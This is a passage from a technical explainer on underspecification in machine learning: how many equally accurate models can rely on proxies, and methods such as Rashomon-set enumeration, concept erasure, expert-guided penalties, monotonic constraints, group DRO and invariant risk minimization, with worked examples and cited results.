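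All these methods can mislead if the data omit a relevant feature. Donnelly, Katta and colleagues (2026) illustrate this with loan repayment data in *Doctor Rashomon and the UNIVERSE of Madness*. The percentage of a person's accounts with an outstanding balance was significantly important when it was the only feature in the analysis. When they added other features, the interval for its importance included zero.

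The UNIVERSE method bounds the importance a feature would have if every relevant feature had been recorded. Suppose income affects repayment but nobody recorded it. At each income level, the best possible predictor is a formula that uses only the recorded features. These formulas may fit the whole population poorly, but if the analyst can bound how poorly, a Rashomon set with a large enough tolerance will contain them all. The method calculates the range of the feature's importance across that set, then widens it to allow for sampling error and for differences between income groups.

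Donnelly and colleagues tested UNIVERSE on four datasets where the true importance was known. They split each dataset in half, fitted a different decision tree to each half, replaced the real outcomes with the trees' predictions, and hid which half each record came from. The method's bounds contained the true importance more often than the target of 80%. However, the researchers gave the method the correct tolerance and the correct allowance for differences between the groups, both of which an analyst has to guess in practice.

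Donnelly and colleagues then applied the method to an external credit score that was important to every near-optimal model of the loan data. The best decision tree misclassified 29% of people. When they raised the permitted error to 32%, the set included a tree that did not rely on the credit score, even assuming that the groups did not differ in ways that affect importance. They conclude that more interpretable features could easily replace the score. This claim is stronger than the result supports, because the bounds show only that an unrecorded feature might make the score unnecessary. Nobody has identified such a feature or tested a model that uses it.

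### Listing every good model

For some simple model classes, a computer can list the whole Rashomon set. Analysts can then calculate any importance measure for every model in the set, or look for one that avoids a particular feature. The TreeFARMS algorithm lists the set for small decision trees, but it needs a tolerance in advance and does not produce the trees in order of quality, so the best trees may be missing if it runs out of time. *SORTeD Rashomon Sets of Sparse Decision Trees* (Arslan, van der Linden and colleagues, 2025) describes a replacement called SORTD that lists the best trees first.

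SORTD uses the fact that a tree's error is the sum of the errors in its two branches. For each possible first split, it keeps a ranked list of subtrees for each side. If the best subtrees have errors of 0.10 each, for example, the best tree with that split has an error of 0.20. The next-best tree replaces one of these subtrees with the next one on its list. If the next subtrees have errors of 0.40 on the left and 0.32 on the right, the two candidate trees have errors of 0.50 and 0.42, so SORTD lists the 0.42 tree next and saves the other for later. It works out further subtrees only when it needs them. Arslan and colleagues report that SORTD is up to 100 times faster than earlier software, and users can stop it whenever they have enough trees.

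*From Sequential Nodes to GPU Batches* (Liu and Lodi, 2026) extends complete listing to generalised linear models, such as linear and logistic regression, with a limit on the number of features. The search repeatedly splits the possible models into those that include a given feature and those that do not, and discards a group if the lowest error any member could have is too high. Processing many groups at once on a graphics processor made the search 10 to 100 times faster. It lists every set of features that can produce a good model, but not every set of weights.

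Correlated features make these lists grow quickly. Arslan and colleagues note that with ten features and trees up to four splits deep, there may be more than a trillion good trees. If each gene in a ten-gene model had five perfect substitutes, there would be about 60 million equally good gene sets. A list that long is of little use by itself, but could easily be summarised as ten groups of six interchangeable genes. For the eye-pressure scores, choosing one variant from each of the 129 clusters allows up to about 10^192 combinations, of which D'Amour and colleagues tried 1,000.

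A complete list of good models covers only one model class. If every good small tree relies on the hour of a blood test, a larger tree or a neural network might predict equally well from the blood values. A model that uses the intended signal may therefore exist even if the list doesn't contain one.

### Retraining and stress-testing

Researchers can't list all the good neural networks, so they usually train a sample of them. The protocol that D'Amour and colleagues used has four steps:

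1. Train several copies of a model, changing only something that should not matter, such as the random seed.
2. Check that the copies have similar scores on an in-distribution test.
3. Run each copy on stress tests that represent what its users need.
4. Compare how much the scores vary on the two kinds of test, and check whether the copies that do best on one also do best on the other.

If the models' scores vary much more on the stress test than on the ordinary test set, that is a sign of underspecification. The kidney-injury models showed this pattern when the researchers changed the recorded times. But stress-test datasets are often small, which increases variation by chance. For a model that is right 90% of the time, measured accuracy has a standard error of 0.3 percentage points on 10,000 cases and 3 points on 100. Analysts should estimate how much variation to expect from sampling error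 before they attribute the rest to models relying on different signals.

The protocol works with any model that developers have the resources to train several times. It also tests how the models behave on realistic data, whereas permutation scores measure the effect of scrambling one column. However, retraining may explore very little of the Rashomon set. Ridge regression is an extreme case, because the seed has no effect on it. In the worked example, with the penalty used earlier, every seed would give a reliance of 1.6 on x1, while reliance on x1 ranges from 1.2 to 6.7 among linear models within 1% of the lowest error.

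This kind of sampling gives a conservative estimate of the range that Fisher and colleagues define, because each good model found shows that the range extends at least as far as that model's reliance. Apart from errors in measuring reliance, adding models can widen the observed range but never narrow it. When an exact calculation is impossible, Fisher and colleagues also suggest widening the sample by deliberately searching for accurate models with very high or very low reliance on a chosen feature.

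Stress tests also find only the problems that their designers thought to look for. Changing the recorded times would not reveal that a kidney model relied on which ward sent the blood sample. If the ward is a column in the data, permuting each column in turn might expose this reliance even if nobody suspected it, although the column's importance score could be small if other columns carry the same information. This method does not work for the background of a photograph, which is spread over thousands of pixels. Someone has to suspect that a network uses the background, and then collect or edit photographs in which it no longer matches the object.

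## Using expert knowledge to restrict what a model relies on

When several models predict equally well, someone who knows which signal the models should use can narrow the choice. A doctor may know that creatinine matters but the hour of the blood test does not, or that a more advanced cancer never improves survival. Genetic fine-mapping can use such knowledge by giving variants with a known function a higher prior probability. More generally, developers can remove the proxy, penalise weights on features that experts have not approved, penalise explanations that credit the wrong features, or fix the direction of each feature's effect.

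### Deleting features

In the worked example with a cause x1 and a proxy x2, deleting x2 solves the problem, because the best remaining model uses x1 alone.

Deletion works less well when other features carry the same information, as they did in the kidney data without the timestamp. Even weakly correlated features can be enough. If k features each have a correlation of r with the deleted feature and are otherwise unrelated to each other, together they explain a share of its variance equal to

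R² = kr² / (1 + (k − 1)r²)

Twenty features that each have a correlation of 0.5 with a deleted feature can together explain 87% of its variance, so a model can reconstruct the deleted feature with a correlation of 0.93. An analyst who removed every feature whose correlation with the deleted one was above 0.7 would keep all twenty.

A more drastic option is to delete every feature that experts have not approved. Wang, Oh and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Credible Models*, tried this when using records of 143,602 hospital stays to predict which patients would catch *Clostridium difficile*, a bowel infection that spreads in hospitals. Of 4,739 features, they kept the 264 that infectious-disease experts had helped them identify as known risk factors. The resulting model had an AUC of 0.598, compared with 0.760 for a lasso that could use all the features. The drop may have come partly from removing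 proxies and partly from removing real risk factors that were missing from the list, and the AUC doesn't show how much each contributed.

### Erasing a concept from a network

Surgical ink in a photograph has no column of its own that a developer could delete. An image network converts each photograph into a representation, often a list of several hundred numbers, many of which the ink may affect. Concept erasure edits these representations so that a classifier can no longer detect a chosen property, called the concept.

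*LEACE* (2023) gives a formula that blocks every linear classifier:

r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is a representation and μ is the average representation. The edit has three steps:

1. W rescales the representation so that its components are uncorrelated and have equal variance.
2. P keeps only the part that is correlated with the concept.
3. W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from x.

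After the edit, inputs with the concept and inputs without it have the same average representation. This is exactly the condition under which no linear classifier can do better at detecting the concept than giving the same answer every time. Of all the linear edits that equalize these averages, this one changes the representations least.

The LEACE researchers tested the method on short biographies, using the language model BERT to predict each person's profession. They erased gender, which is correlated with profession, from BERT's representations. They measured bias as the typical difference between women and men in how often the classifier recognised the right profession. Erasure reduced this gap from 0.198 to 0.084, and accuracy fell only from 79.3% to 77.3%. But when they refitted the classifier on the edited representations, the gap rose to 0.158. This reversed about two-thirds of the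 improvement, even though the classifier was linear and no linear classifier could predict gender from those representations.

### How erasure damages the intended signal

Erasing the proxy x2 in the worked example does something very different from deleting it. LEACE removes everything linearly correlated with x2, including nearly all of x1. This leaves only the feature x1 − 0.99·x2, and the best model that uses it has an error of 1.98, compared with 2.00 for always predicting the average. The edited data are uncorrelated with x2, but the model still depends on x2, with a weight of −0.99. The ideal model, which ignores x2, would fail the test for erasure because its predictions have a correlation of 0.99 with x2.

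Older erasure methods can do even more damage. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied one that repeatedly trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and deletes the direction it uses. They considered a case that should be easy, in which the concept and the main task affect separate features and the concept's features identify it perfectly. They proved that the classifier will also use the main task's features if these agree with the concept in the examples closest to the classifier's boundary, because using both sets of features separates examples with and without the concept by a wider margin. Deleting the classifier's direction then damages the main task's features or mixes them with the concept's.

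Kumar and colleagues started with models that did not use the concept, so a correct method would have left them unchanged. One task was to decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and the concept was the presence of negation words such as "never", which are more common in contradictions. At every tested level of correlation between the label and the concept, repeated deletion eventually reduced accuracy to chance. Stopping early did not solve the problem. In artificial data where the label and the concept agreed 80% of the time, the model was already more sensitive to the concept when its accuracy began to fall.

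Kumar and colleagues also tested adversarial removal, which trains the network to predict the label while preventing a second classifier from detecting the concept. It reduced reliance on negation words without eliminating it, and made no significant difference on two datasets of tweets. The method falls short partly because detecting a concept in a representation is a poor measure of whether the network relies on it. If the label and the concept agree in 80% of cases, even a representation that encodes only the label will identify the concept 80% of the time.

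For a yes-or-no concept, LEACE removes only one direction, so it cannot destroy a representation through repeated deletion. However, removing the concept still conflicts with preserving a signal correlated with it. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated this conflict with 19,237 chest X-rays. The task was to detect a pneumothorax, which is air trapped around the lung, and the concept was a chest tube, which doctors insert to drain the air. A network can detect treated cases from the tube instead of the lung. Of the images with a tube, 88% showed a pneumothorax, compared with 11% of those without.

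Suppose a linear model gives an average score of 1 to images with a pneumothorax and 0 to the others, whether or not a tube is present. The average score is then 0.88 for images with a tube and 0.11 for those without. Erasure requires these averages to be equal, and the model can equalize them by subtracting 0.77 from the score of every image with a tube. Images with both a pneumothorax and a tube then score 0.23 on average, while those with a pneumothorax but no tube still score 1. He and colleagues prove more generally that if the label and the concept are associated, no linear score can predict the label, have the same average with and without the concept, and also ignore the concept among cases with the same label.

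This probably also explains the result for the biographies. The bias measure compared women and men within the same profession, and those averages can differ even when the overall averages are equal.

The table shows AUCs from the X-ray experiment. The last column is for a variant that He and colleagues propose, which removes only the differences between images that have the same diagnosis but differ in whether they show a tube.

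| Test | Original | LEACE | Erasure within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a pneumothorax with a linear model | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| The same, using only images without a tube | 0.886 | 0.808 | 0.854 |
| Detecting the tube among images with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

The second row matters most for a hospital that wants to find untreated cases. These images contain no tube, so the original model can't have relied on one to detect the pneumothorax, yet both kinds of erasure made detection worse. In the third row, attackers that were allowed to be nonlinear could still detect the tube fairly well after either edit. A nonlinear model for the pneumothorax also lost much less accuracy, going from 0.918 to 0.897 with LEACE. The edits therefore mostly hid information from linear models instead of removing it.

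He and colleagues designed their variant to protect patients' privacy, and for that purpose it is clearly better than LEACE here, because it hides the tube about as well and loses less accuracy. But it requires labels for both the diagnosis and the tube, and enough images of every combination of the two. Only about 100 of the images available for fitting showed a tube without a pneumothorax, so the edit was imprecise for that group.

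In *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal*, Holsteg, Ravfogel and Wouters (2025) designed a linear edit that erases a concept from a representation while keeping the representation's covariance with the label unchanged. They also proved that all edits that erase the same directions lead to identical predictions if a linear model is then refit without a penalty. Their method can therefore help only when the final layer stays fixed or is refit with a penalty. In tests with a ridge penalty, its advantage over LEACE grew as the label and the concept became more correlated.

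Nonlinear erasure blocks more classifiers but has the same trade-off. In a simulation in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026), detection of the concept stayed at chance and unrelated information survived almost perfectly, but information correlated with the concept was damaged more as the correlation grew. Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar (2026), in *MANCE*, try to limit the damage by editing representations only in directions along which natural representations vary. This can prevent unnecessary damage, but it can't preserve information that would reveal the concept on its own.

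### Favouring features that experts approve

Wang and colleagues developed a gentler alternative to deletion for linear models. Experts mark some features as approved, and a penalty called EYE ("expert yielded estimates") favours those features when the data do not clearly prefer others. Let A be the sum of the absolute weights on the unapproved features, and let B be the square root of the sum of the squared weights on the approved ones. Then

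EYE penalty = A + √(A² + B²)

Suppose an approved and an unapproved feature are exact copies, and the best fit needs a total weight of 1. The penalty is 1 if all the weight is on the approved feature, 1.21 if it is split equally between the two, and 2 if it is all on the unapproved one. If several copies are approved, the penalty spreads the weight equally among them, as ridge does. If none are approved, it becomes an ordinary lasso penalty.

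A simpler approach is to add a ridge penalty on the approved features to a lasso penalty on the rest. Wang and colleagues show that this can fail because the squared penalty grows faster than the absolute one at large weights. Suppose two features are identical but only one is approved, and the penalty is half the squared weight on the approved feature plus the absolute weight on the other. If the best fit needs a total weight of 1, all of it goes to the approved feature. If it needs a total of 3, the approved feature gets only 1 and the other gets 2. EYE avoids this because doubling all the weights doubles its penalty, so the preferred split does not depend on their size.

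Wang and colleagues tested EYE on the hospital infections and on deaths in intensive care. The intensive care data covered 4,000 patients and 130 features. They treated 16 of these features as approved because each was either age or part of an established severity score. They measured agreement with the experts by average precision, which is 1 if every approved feature has a larger weight than every unapproved feature.

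| Model | Infection: AUC | Infection: agreement | Intensive care: AUC | Intensive care: agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lasso | 0.760 | 0.032 | 0.823 | 0.131 |
| EYE | 0.753 | 0.204 | 0.815 | 0.671 |
| Approved features only | 0.598 | 1 | 0.754 | 1 |
| EYE with a randomly shuffled list | 0.748 | 0.031 | 0.792 | 0.589 |

The EYE models matched the experts' judgments much more closely than the lasso models did and lost less than 0.01 in AUC on both tasks. One would expect this if many approved features had close substitutes. The infection model was tested on a later year at the same hospital, and the intensive care model on a random quarter of the patients. Neither test was designed to break the correlations, so the results show that EYE can change which features a model uses, but not that the model would perform better elsewhere.

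### Penalising explanations

Neural networks do not have one weight per feature, so a penalty on weights cannot target a proxy directly. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, instead penalise the network's input gradients, which measure how much its output changes when an input changes slightly. An expert marks the inputs that should not matter, and training minimises

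loss = prediction error + λ₁ Σₙ Σ_d (A_nd · ∂/∂x_nd Σₖ log ŷₙₖ)² + λ₂ Σᵢ θᵢ²

Here A_nd is 1 if input d should not matter in case n and 0 otherwise, and ŷₙₖ is the predicted probability of class k. The second term penalises sensitivity to the marked inputs, and the third is a ridge penalty on the network's weights θ. In photographs of birds, for example, A could mark the background pixels.

Wang and colleagues point out that the gradient penalty in a linear model amounts to a ridge penalty on the marked features alone. In the worked example, a penalty of any strength gives x1 a weight of 1 and x2 a weight of 0, because the best model already ignores x2. The penalty can also correct a structural failure, but the model becomes slightly less accurate while the correlation holds. If the instrument for x1 adds a measurement error with variance 0.02, the most accurate model gives half the weight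 to the proxy, x2, and has a prediction error of 1.01. A very strong penalty on x2 raises the prediction error to 1.02. When the correlation falls to 0, the penalised model's error stays at 1.02, while the unpenalised model's error rises to about 1.5.

CDEP, introduced in *Interpretations are useful* (2019), penalises a different kind of explanation. It uses contextual decomposition, a method that calculates how much a chosen group of inputs contributes to a network's output. Experts can therefore mark a whole region of an image or an interaction between features. *Improving performance of deep learning models with axiomatic attribution priors* (2019) writes the loss as

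loss = prediction error + λ Σᵢ Ω(Φ(θ, xᵢ, sᵢ))

where sᵢ is the marked group in case i, Φ is its contribution, and Ω is the penalty on that contribution. The same paper notes that contextual decomposition needs special rules for each type of layer, which can make it difficult or impossible to use with some networks, including those built on attention.

Both penalties work well when the proxy is easy to annotate. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) compares them on images of handwritten digits and clothing with an added decoy, a mark that predicts the label in the training set but not in the test set. The numbers are test accuracies.

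| Training | Digits | Clothing |
|---|---|---|
| No decoy in the images | 98.8% | 89.1% |
| Decoy, no penalty | 78.9% | 58.3% |
| Decoy, gradient penalty | 98.8% | 89.4% |
| Decoy, CDEP | 97.1% | 76.7% |

The gradient penalty restored all the lost accuracy on both datasets, while CDEP restored most of it on the digits and a little over half on the clothing. On real photographs of skin lesions, neither penalty changed accuracy by more than 1.2 percentage points. The decoy experiments are unusually favourable to the penalties because the researchers knew exactly which pixels contained the proxy, no other part of the image carried the same information, and the object alone was enough to predict the label.

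A network can keep either penalty low and still use the proxy through other inputs. If an expert marks only the timestamp in the kidney records, a network can infer the time of day from the combination of tests and incur no penalty, because its output is not sensitive to the timestamp itself. To prevent this, the expert would have to mark every input that reveals the hour. Those inputs include laboratory tests that also measure physiology, and penalising them would reduce the network's use of the intended signal.

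Another limitation of gradients is that they describe the network only very close to each training case. If the proxy is recorded as 0 or 1, the network's output can be flat near both values but rise steeply in between. The gradient with respect to the proxy is then zero for every patient, even though changing the proxy from 0 to 1 might raise the predicted risk from 10% to 90%. Comparing the predictions at 0 and 1 would reveal this effect.

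A penalty on explanations also inherits the faults of the attribution method it uses. Some Shapley values, for example, credit the proxy for predictions that come only from x1. Penalising that credit would penalise the model for using x1, which is the cause.

### Fixing the direction of an effect

Experts often know whether a feature should raise or lower a prediction, even if they can't say by how much. A monotonic constraint builds this into the model. If a feature should never improve the predicted chance of survival f, the constraint is

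f(b, other features) ≤ f(a, other features) whenever b > a

where a and b are two values of that feature and the other features stay the same. In a linear model, this simply fixes the sign of the weight. In a decision tree, the software can reject splits that would break the rule.

In the worked example, requiring that an increase in either feature never lower the prediction still allows any split of positive weight between x1 and x2, as uniLasso's restriction on signs does. Among models within 1% of the lowest error whose weights add up to 1, this requirement lowers the maximum weight on the cause from 1.71 to 1 but leaves the minimum at 0.29, so the proxy can still have most of the weight. A model that ignores x1 entirely also meets the requirement, because its prediction does not change with x1.

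Constraints are more useful when the most accurate formula subtracts a correlated marker. In the earlier example of two medical markers, such a formula had an AUC of 0.97, which dropped to about 0.76 when the correlation disappeared. A rule that neither marker may lower the predicted risk would have kept the AUC at 0.90 with or without the correlation. Whether this stability is worth the lower initial AUC depends on how likely the correlation is to change.

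### Monotonic constraints for prostate cancer

In *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning*, Vallon, Overman and colleagues (2025) tested monotonic constraints using the records of 85,432 men in a US cancer database. The men were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and treated with surgery or radiation. The models used 23 features to predict whether each man would be alive ten years after treatment, and about 75% were.

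To choose the constraints, Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how an increase in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They looked for features on which most of the clinicians agreed, discussed these with their main clinical collaborator, and settled on nine that should never improve survival:

- age at diagnosis and a score for other illnesses
- four measures of how far the cancer has spread (the T, N and M stages and the overall stage group)
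- the highest level of PSA, a protein in the blood, before treatment
- the primary and secondary Gleason patterns, which describe how abnormal the cancer cells look

They then trained boosted decision trees with and without the constraints on 68,345 of the patients. Both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the remaining patients. In the unconstrained model, predicted survival rose and fell erratically as the T stage, PSA or secondary Gleason pattern increased, even at values common in the training data. The constrained model's predicted survival never rose as any of these increased. The constraints removed behaviour that the clinicians considered wrong without visibly reducing accuracy, which suggests that the erratic behaviour was due to underspecification.

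Vallon and colleagues also varied the number of training patients from 100 to 8,000, drawing 300 samples of each size. The constrained models were more accurate with 100 or 200 patients, when expert knowledge can make up for the shortage of data. With more patients, the two kinds of model were about equally accurate. The differences between their predictions shrank as the training set grew, but levelled off within this range instead of disappearing. This fits a systematic difference between the two training methods better than it fits sampling error alone.

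The study did not measure how the constrained models divided their reliance between correlated features. The stage group summarises information in the T, N and M stages, so one constrained model could rely mainly on the group and another on the T stage. The other 14 features, which included the type of hospital, insurance status and the average income in the patient's area, had no constraints and could still act as proxies. Vallon and colleagues tested only on patients from the same database, so the study does not show whether the constrained model would transfer better to patients outside it.

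They also tested whether clinicians could recognise the constrained model. Six clinicians each looked at 36 patients, 216 in total. For each patient, they saw a bar chart for each model showing the five features that contributed most to its prediction according to SHAP. Without knowing how the models differed, they chose the one that seemed to make the better prediction. The models were trained on sets of 400 patients, a size at which the two kinds performed similarly but behaved differently.

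The clinicians chose the constrained model 47.7% of the time (95% confidence interval 41.2% to 54.2%), so they showed no overall preference for it. Their odds of choosing it rose by about 34% with each additional unit of distance between the two models' SHAP values (p = 0.031), and the average distance was around 5 units. Vallon and colleagues conclude that clinicians can tell the models apart when the differences are large enough, which would make it possible to train risk models on clinicians' preferences.

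The evidence for that conclusion is weak. Clinicians chose the constrained model slightly less than half the time overall, so a rising trend suggests that they tended to prefer the unconstrained model when the charts were similar. To show that they recognised the constrained model, they would need to have chosen it clearly more than half the time when the charts were very different, but Vallon and colleagues do not report that figure. The charts may also have been unsuitable for this test, because a violation of monotonicity appears when a feature changes, for example if predicted survival improves from one cancer stage to the next, and a chart of one patient shows only one stage. Asking clinicians directly which way each feature should affect the prediction was more productive than asking them to judge finished predictions.

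### When the expert is wrong

Expert knowledge is most useful when the data cannot separate two signals, but that is also when the data are least able to correct an expert's mistake. The table shows the results of applying the EYE penalty to the worked example with unlimited data and a penalty strength of 0.1, as in the earlier comparison of ridge and the lasso.

| Features the expert approves | Weight on x1 (cause) | Weight on x2 (proxy) | Error at correlation 0.99 | Error at correlation 0 |
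|---|---|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.95 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| x2 | 0.21 | 0.74 | 1.01 | 2.17 |
| Both | 0.54 | 0.42 | 1.01 | 1.39 |

Approving the proxy instead of the cause raises the error on the original data by only about 1%. A developer who fitted both versions would need to test them on the same 1,200 or so records for the difference in error to be twice its standard error. When the correlation disappears, the error more than doubles, and the model does worse than one that always predicts the average. Approving both features is also harmful, because the penalty then splits the weight between them, much as ridge regression does.

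To test the effect of wrong advice, Wang and colleagues randomly shuffled the list of approved features. In the infection data, the model relied little on the shuffled list and its AUC barely changed. They see this as an advantage, because low agreement can alert users that the data contradict the experts. In the intensive care data, the model relied on the shuffled list almost as much as on the real one, with an agreement score of 0.589, and its AUC fell by only 0.023. High agreement in these data was therefore almost no evidence that the experts were right. Wang and colleagues suspect that the approved and unapproved features were so strongly correlated that either set could predict deaths.

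They also simulated mistaken experts and found no loss of accuracy, but the simulated experts could never make the most relevant mistake, which is to approve a proxy over the cause it is correlated with. The simulation generated groups of features with a correlation of 0.95 and decided at random how much each group affected the outcome. An expert could therefore approve features from a group that hardly mattered, but within each group the effect always came from the approved features.

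Vallon and colleagues tested wrong constraints by reversing all nine, so that greater age or a more advanced cancer could never lower predicted survival. Accuracy fell at every training set size, which shows that the data strongly contradicted the reversed constraints as a set. It is less clear whether one wrong constraint would noticeably reduce accuracy. If the T stage constraint were wrong, for example, the model could stop using that feature and get much of the same information from the stage group.

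An expert's constraint can be right even if it lowers the model's accuracy. In the pneumonia data, where intensive treatment made asthma look protective, a doctor would rightly insist that asthma must not lower a patient's predicted risk. That constraint would make the model less accurate on the hospital's records. It would also fix only part of the problem, because the model would probably treat asthma as having no effect, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous.

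## Adding data in which the signals come apart

Even a few records in which two correlated signals disagree can reveal an expert's mistake, and with enough such records the developer may not need the expert's advice.

If a tenth of the training records in the worked example come from a source where the cause x1 and the proxy x2 are uncorrelated, the overall correlation falls from 0.99 to about 0.89. Moving all the weight to the proxy then raises the mean squared error by 2(1 − 0.89), or about 0.22, instead of 0.02. More than 90% of that increase comes from the new records. An analyst needs about 5,000 records of this mixture to reduce the standard error of the weights to 0.03, compared with 50,000 of the original kind.

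The new records also reduce the weight that the proxy receives under a penalty. With the ridge penalty used earlier, that weight falls from 0.43 to 0.21 on the mixture. It falls to 0.05 if the analyst counts each uncorrelated record nine times, so that these records make up half the total. The new records reduce structural failures too. When the instrument for x1 is slightly inaccurate, the proxy's weight in the most accurate model falls from 0.50 to 0.08 on the mixture.

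### Editing examples

If the missing cases are rare, developers can sometimes make them by copying real cases, changing one signal and keeping the label. These copies are called counterfactual examples. In the worked example, replacing x2 in a tenth of the records with values from other records has the same effect as collecting uncorrelated data, and least squares gives the cause a weight of 1 and the proxy a weight of 0.

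The editor has to know which signal to change. Replacing x1 instead, while keeping the outcomes, gives weights of 0.09 on the cause and 0.91 on the proxy. When the correlation disappears, that model has an error of 2.67, worse than the 2.00 from always predicting the average. Training on edited copies makes a model ignore whatever the editor changed, whether or not it affects the outcome. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) describes data augmentation, the routine cropping, flipping and recolouring of training images, as a form of feature removal.

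Some signals are hard to edit. Changing the hour in a kidney patient's record is not enough, because a model can still infer the original hour from the tests that staff ordered. A realistic edited record would need the tests that staff would have ordered at the new hour, which may be unknown.

Developers can also add too many unusual cases. *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025) fine-tuned two models that answer questions about images, varying the share of training examples that contained a misleading correlation. A larger share improved accuracy on kinds of misleading correlation absent from the fine-tuning data but reduced accuracy on ordinary images.

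### Giving more weight to rare groups

Many datasets already contain a few cases that break the correlation, but ordinary training minimises the average error, so these cases have little influence. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built a dataset called Waterbirds to study this. They pasted photographs of waterbirds and landbirds onto pictures of water or land, usually matching the bird to its habitat. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images showed a waterbird on land.

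Their method, group DRO (distributionally robust optimisation), divides the training data into groups by label and proxy, which makes four groups here. It then minimises the error of whichever group has the highest:

minimise over models f: the maximum over groups g of the average loss of f in group g

This objective alone is often not enough, because a large network can fit every training image, including the 56 waterbirds on land, leaving the training loss close to zero in all groups. Sagawa and colleagues therefore combined group DRO with a much stronger ridge penalty or with early stopping, both of which prevent a perfect fit. The table shows test accuracy in the worst group. In the second dataset, CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair in photographs of celebrities. Gender is the proxy, because fewer than 1% of the training images show blond men.

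| Training | Waterbirds: ordinary | Waterbirds: group DRO | CelebA: ordinary | CelebA: group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard settings | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ridge penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation made ordinary training worse for the rare groups. A network that cannot fit every example lowers its average error most by fitting the common groups, where the background or the person's gender already predicts the label well. Group DRO slightly lowered average accuracy. On CelebA it was 91.8% with early stopping, compared with 94.8% for ordinary training at standard settings.

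### Retraining only the last layer

A network that relies on the background may still have learned to recognise the bird. Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trained a network on a version of Waterbirds in which every background matched its bird. The network was right only 38.4% of the time in the worst group of a test set with mixed backgrounds, but about 94% of the time on the same kinds of birds against plain grey. It had learned the features for recognising birds, but its last layer gave too much weight to the background features.

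Their remedy has three steps:

1. Train a network on all the data in the ordinary way.
2. Discard the last layer and keep the rest of the network fixed.
3. Fit a new last layer to a small sample in which all groups are equally common.

On the standard Waterbirds data, this raised worst-group accuracy from 74.9% to 92.9%. Group DRO reached 91.4% in the same comparison, but it requires group labels for the whole training set. Average accuracy, weighted by how common the groups were in training, fell from 98.1% to 94.2%, because the background helps classify most of those images.

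Edited images can serve as the balanced sample. Kirichenko and colleagues retrained the last layer of another network on a mixture of original photographs and copies with randomly swapped backgrounds. The network became more accurate on objects against unfamiliar backgrounds and lost little accuracy on the originals.

The method can't recover a signal that the network never learned. Kirichenko and colleagues repeated Shah and colleagues' experiment, in which each image shows a digit above a picture of a car or truck. When the digit matched the label in every training image, the network's internal features contained too little information about the vehicle for a new last layer to work well. When the digit didn't match the label in 1% of the images, a new last layer could identify the vehicle almost as accurately as a network trained without the digits. The Waterbirds networks had an advantage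 because they had already been trained on a large collection of photographs.

Results on medical data are less encouraging. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, found that retraining the last layer can improve accuracy in the worst group but leaves models susceptible to proxies. *BiasFlow* (2026) points out that high accuracy in the worst group does not show that the earlier layers ignore the proxy. This matters if a hospital later refits the last layer on its own unbalanced records, because the proxy is still available to that layer.

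Both methods also require someone to identify the proxy and label it. *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025) adds that a small group may not represent the full variety of such cases, and that groups become smaller when there are several proxies. For example, a yes-or-no label and five yes-or-no proxies produce 64 groups. Some methods guess which training cases belong to the rare groups, often by finding the cases that an initial model gets wrong. But according to Kirichenko and colleagues, virtually all of these methods still use group labels to tune their settings.

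### Looking for relationships that stay the same

If nobody knows what the proxy is, differences between sources of data may reveal it. Suppose the correlation between x1 and x2 is 0.99 at one hospital and 0.5 at another. A model that uses only x2 needs a weight of 0.99 at the first hospital and 0.5 at the second, while a model that uses only x1 needs a weight of 1 at both.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, turned this idea into a training method, known as IRM. They call each source an environment, and look for a representation of the inputs on which the same final classifier is optimal in every environment. Their practical version minimises

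Σₑ [Rₑ(Φ) + λ · (gradient of Rₑ(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)²]

where Φ is the model's prediction and Rₑ is its average error in environment e. The gradient is zero if multiplying all the predictions in that environment by a constant slightly above or below 1 would not reduce the error. For a model that predicts c·x2 in the worked example, the gradient is proportional to c(c − ρₑ), where ρₑ is the local correlation. No value of c except zero makes this vanish at both hospitals, so a strong penalty rules out the proxy-only model.

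Ordinary least squares on the pooled records would also find the right weights here, because x2 adds nothing once x1 is known. IRM is meant for harder cases in which the unstable signal is the more accurate one. Arjovsky and colleagues built such a case from images of handwritten digits, labelled by whether the digit was below 5. They reversed the label at random in 25% of the images, so shape alone could give at most 75% accuracy. They coloured the digits so colour matched the label 80% of the time in one training environment, 90% in the other and 10% in the test environment. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy on the training environments but 17.1% on the test environment. IRM reached 70.8% on the training environments and 66.9% on the test environment. A network given only grey images reached 73.0% on the test environment.

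A model can have a penalty of zero and still use the proxy. For example, the prediction 0.5·x1 + 0.5·x2 has a penalty of zero whatever the correlation, as long as both features have the same variance. IRM would still select x1 in this example, but only because its prediction error is lower. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that the practical version of IRM can miss the invariant predictor even in simple problems.

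### How many environments are enough

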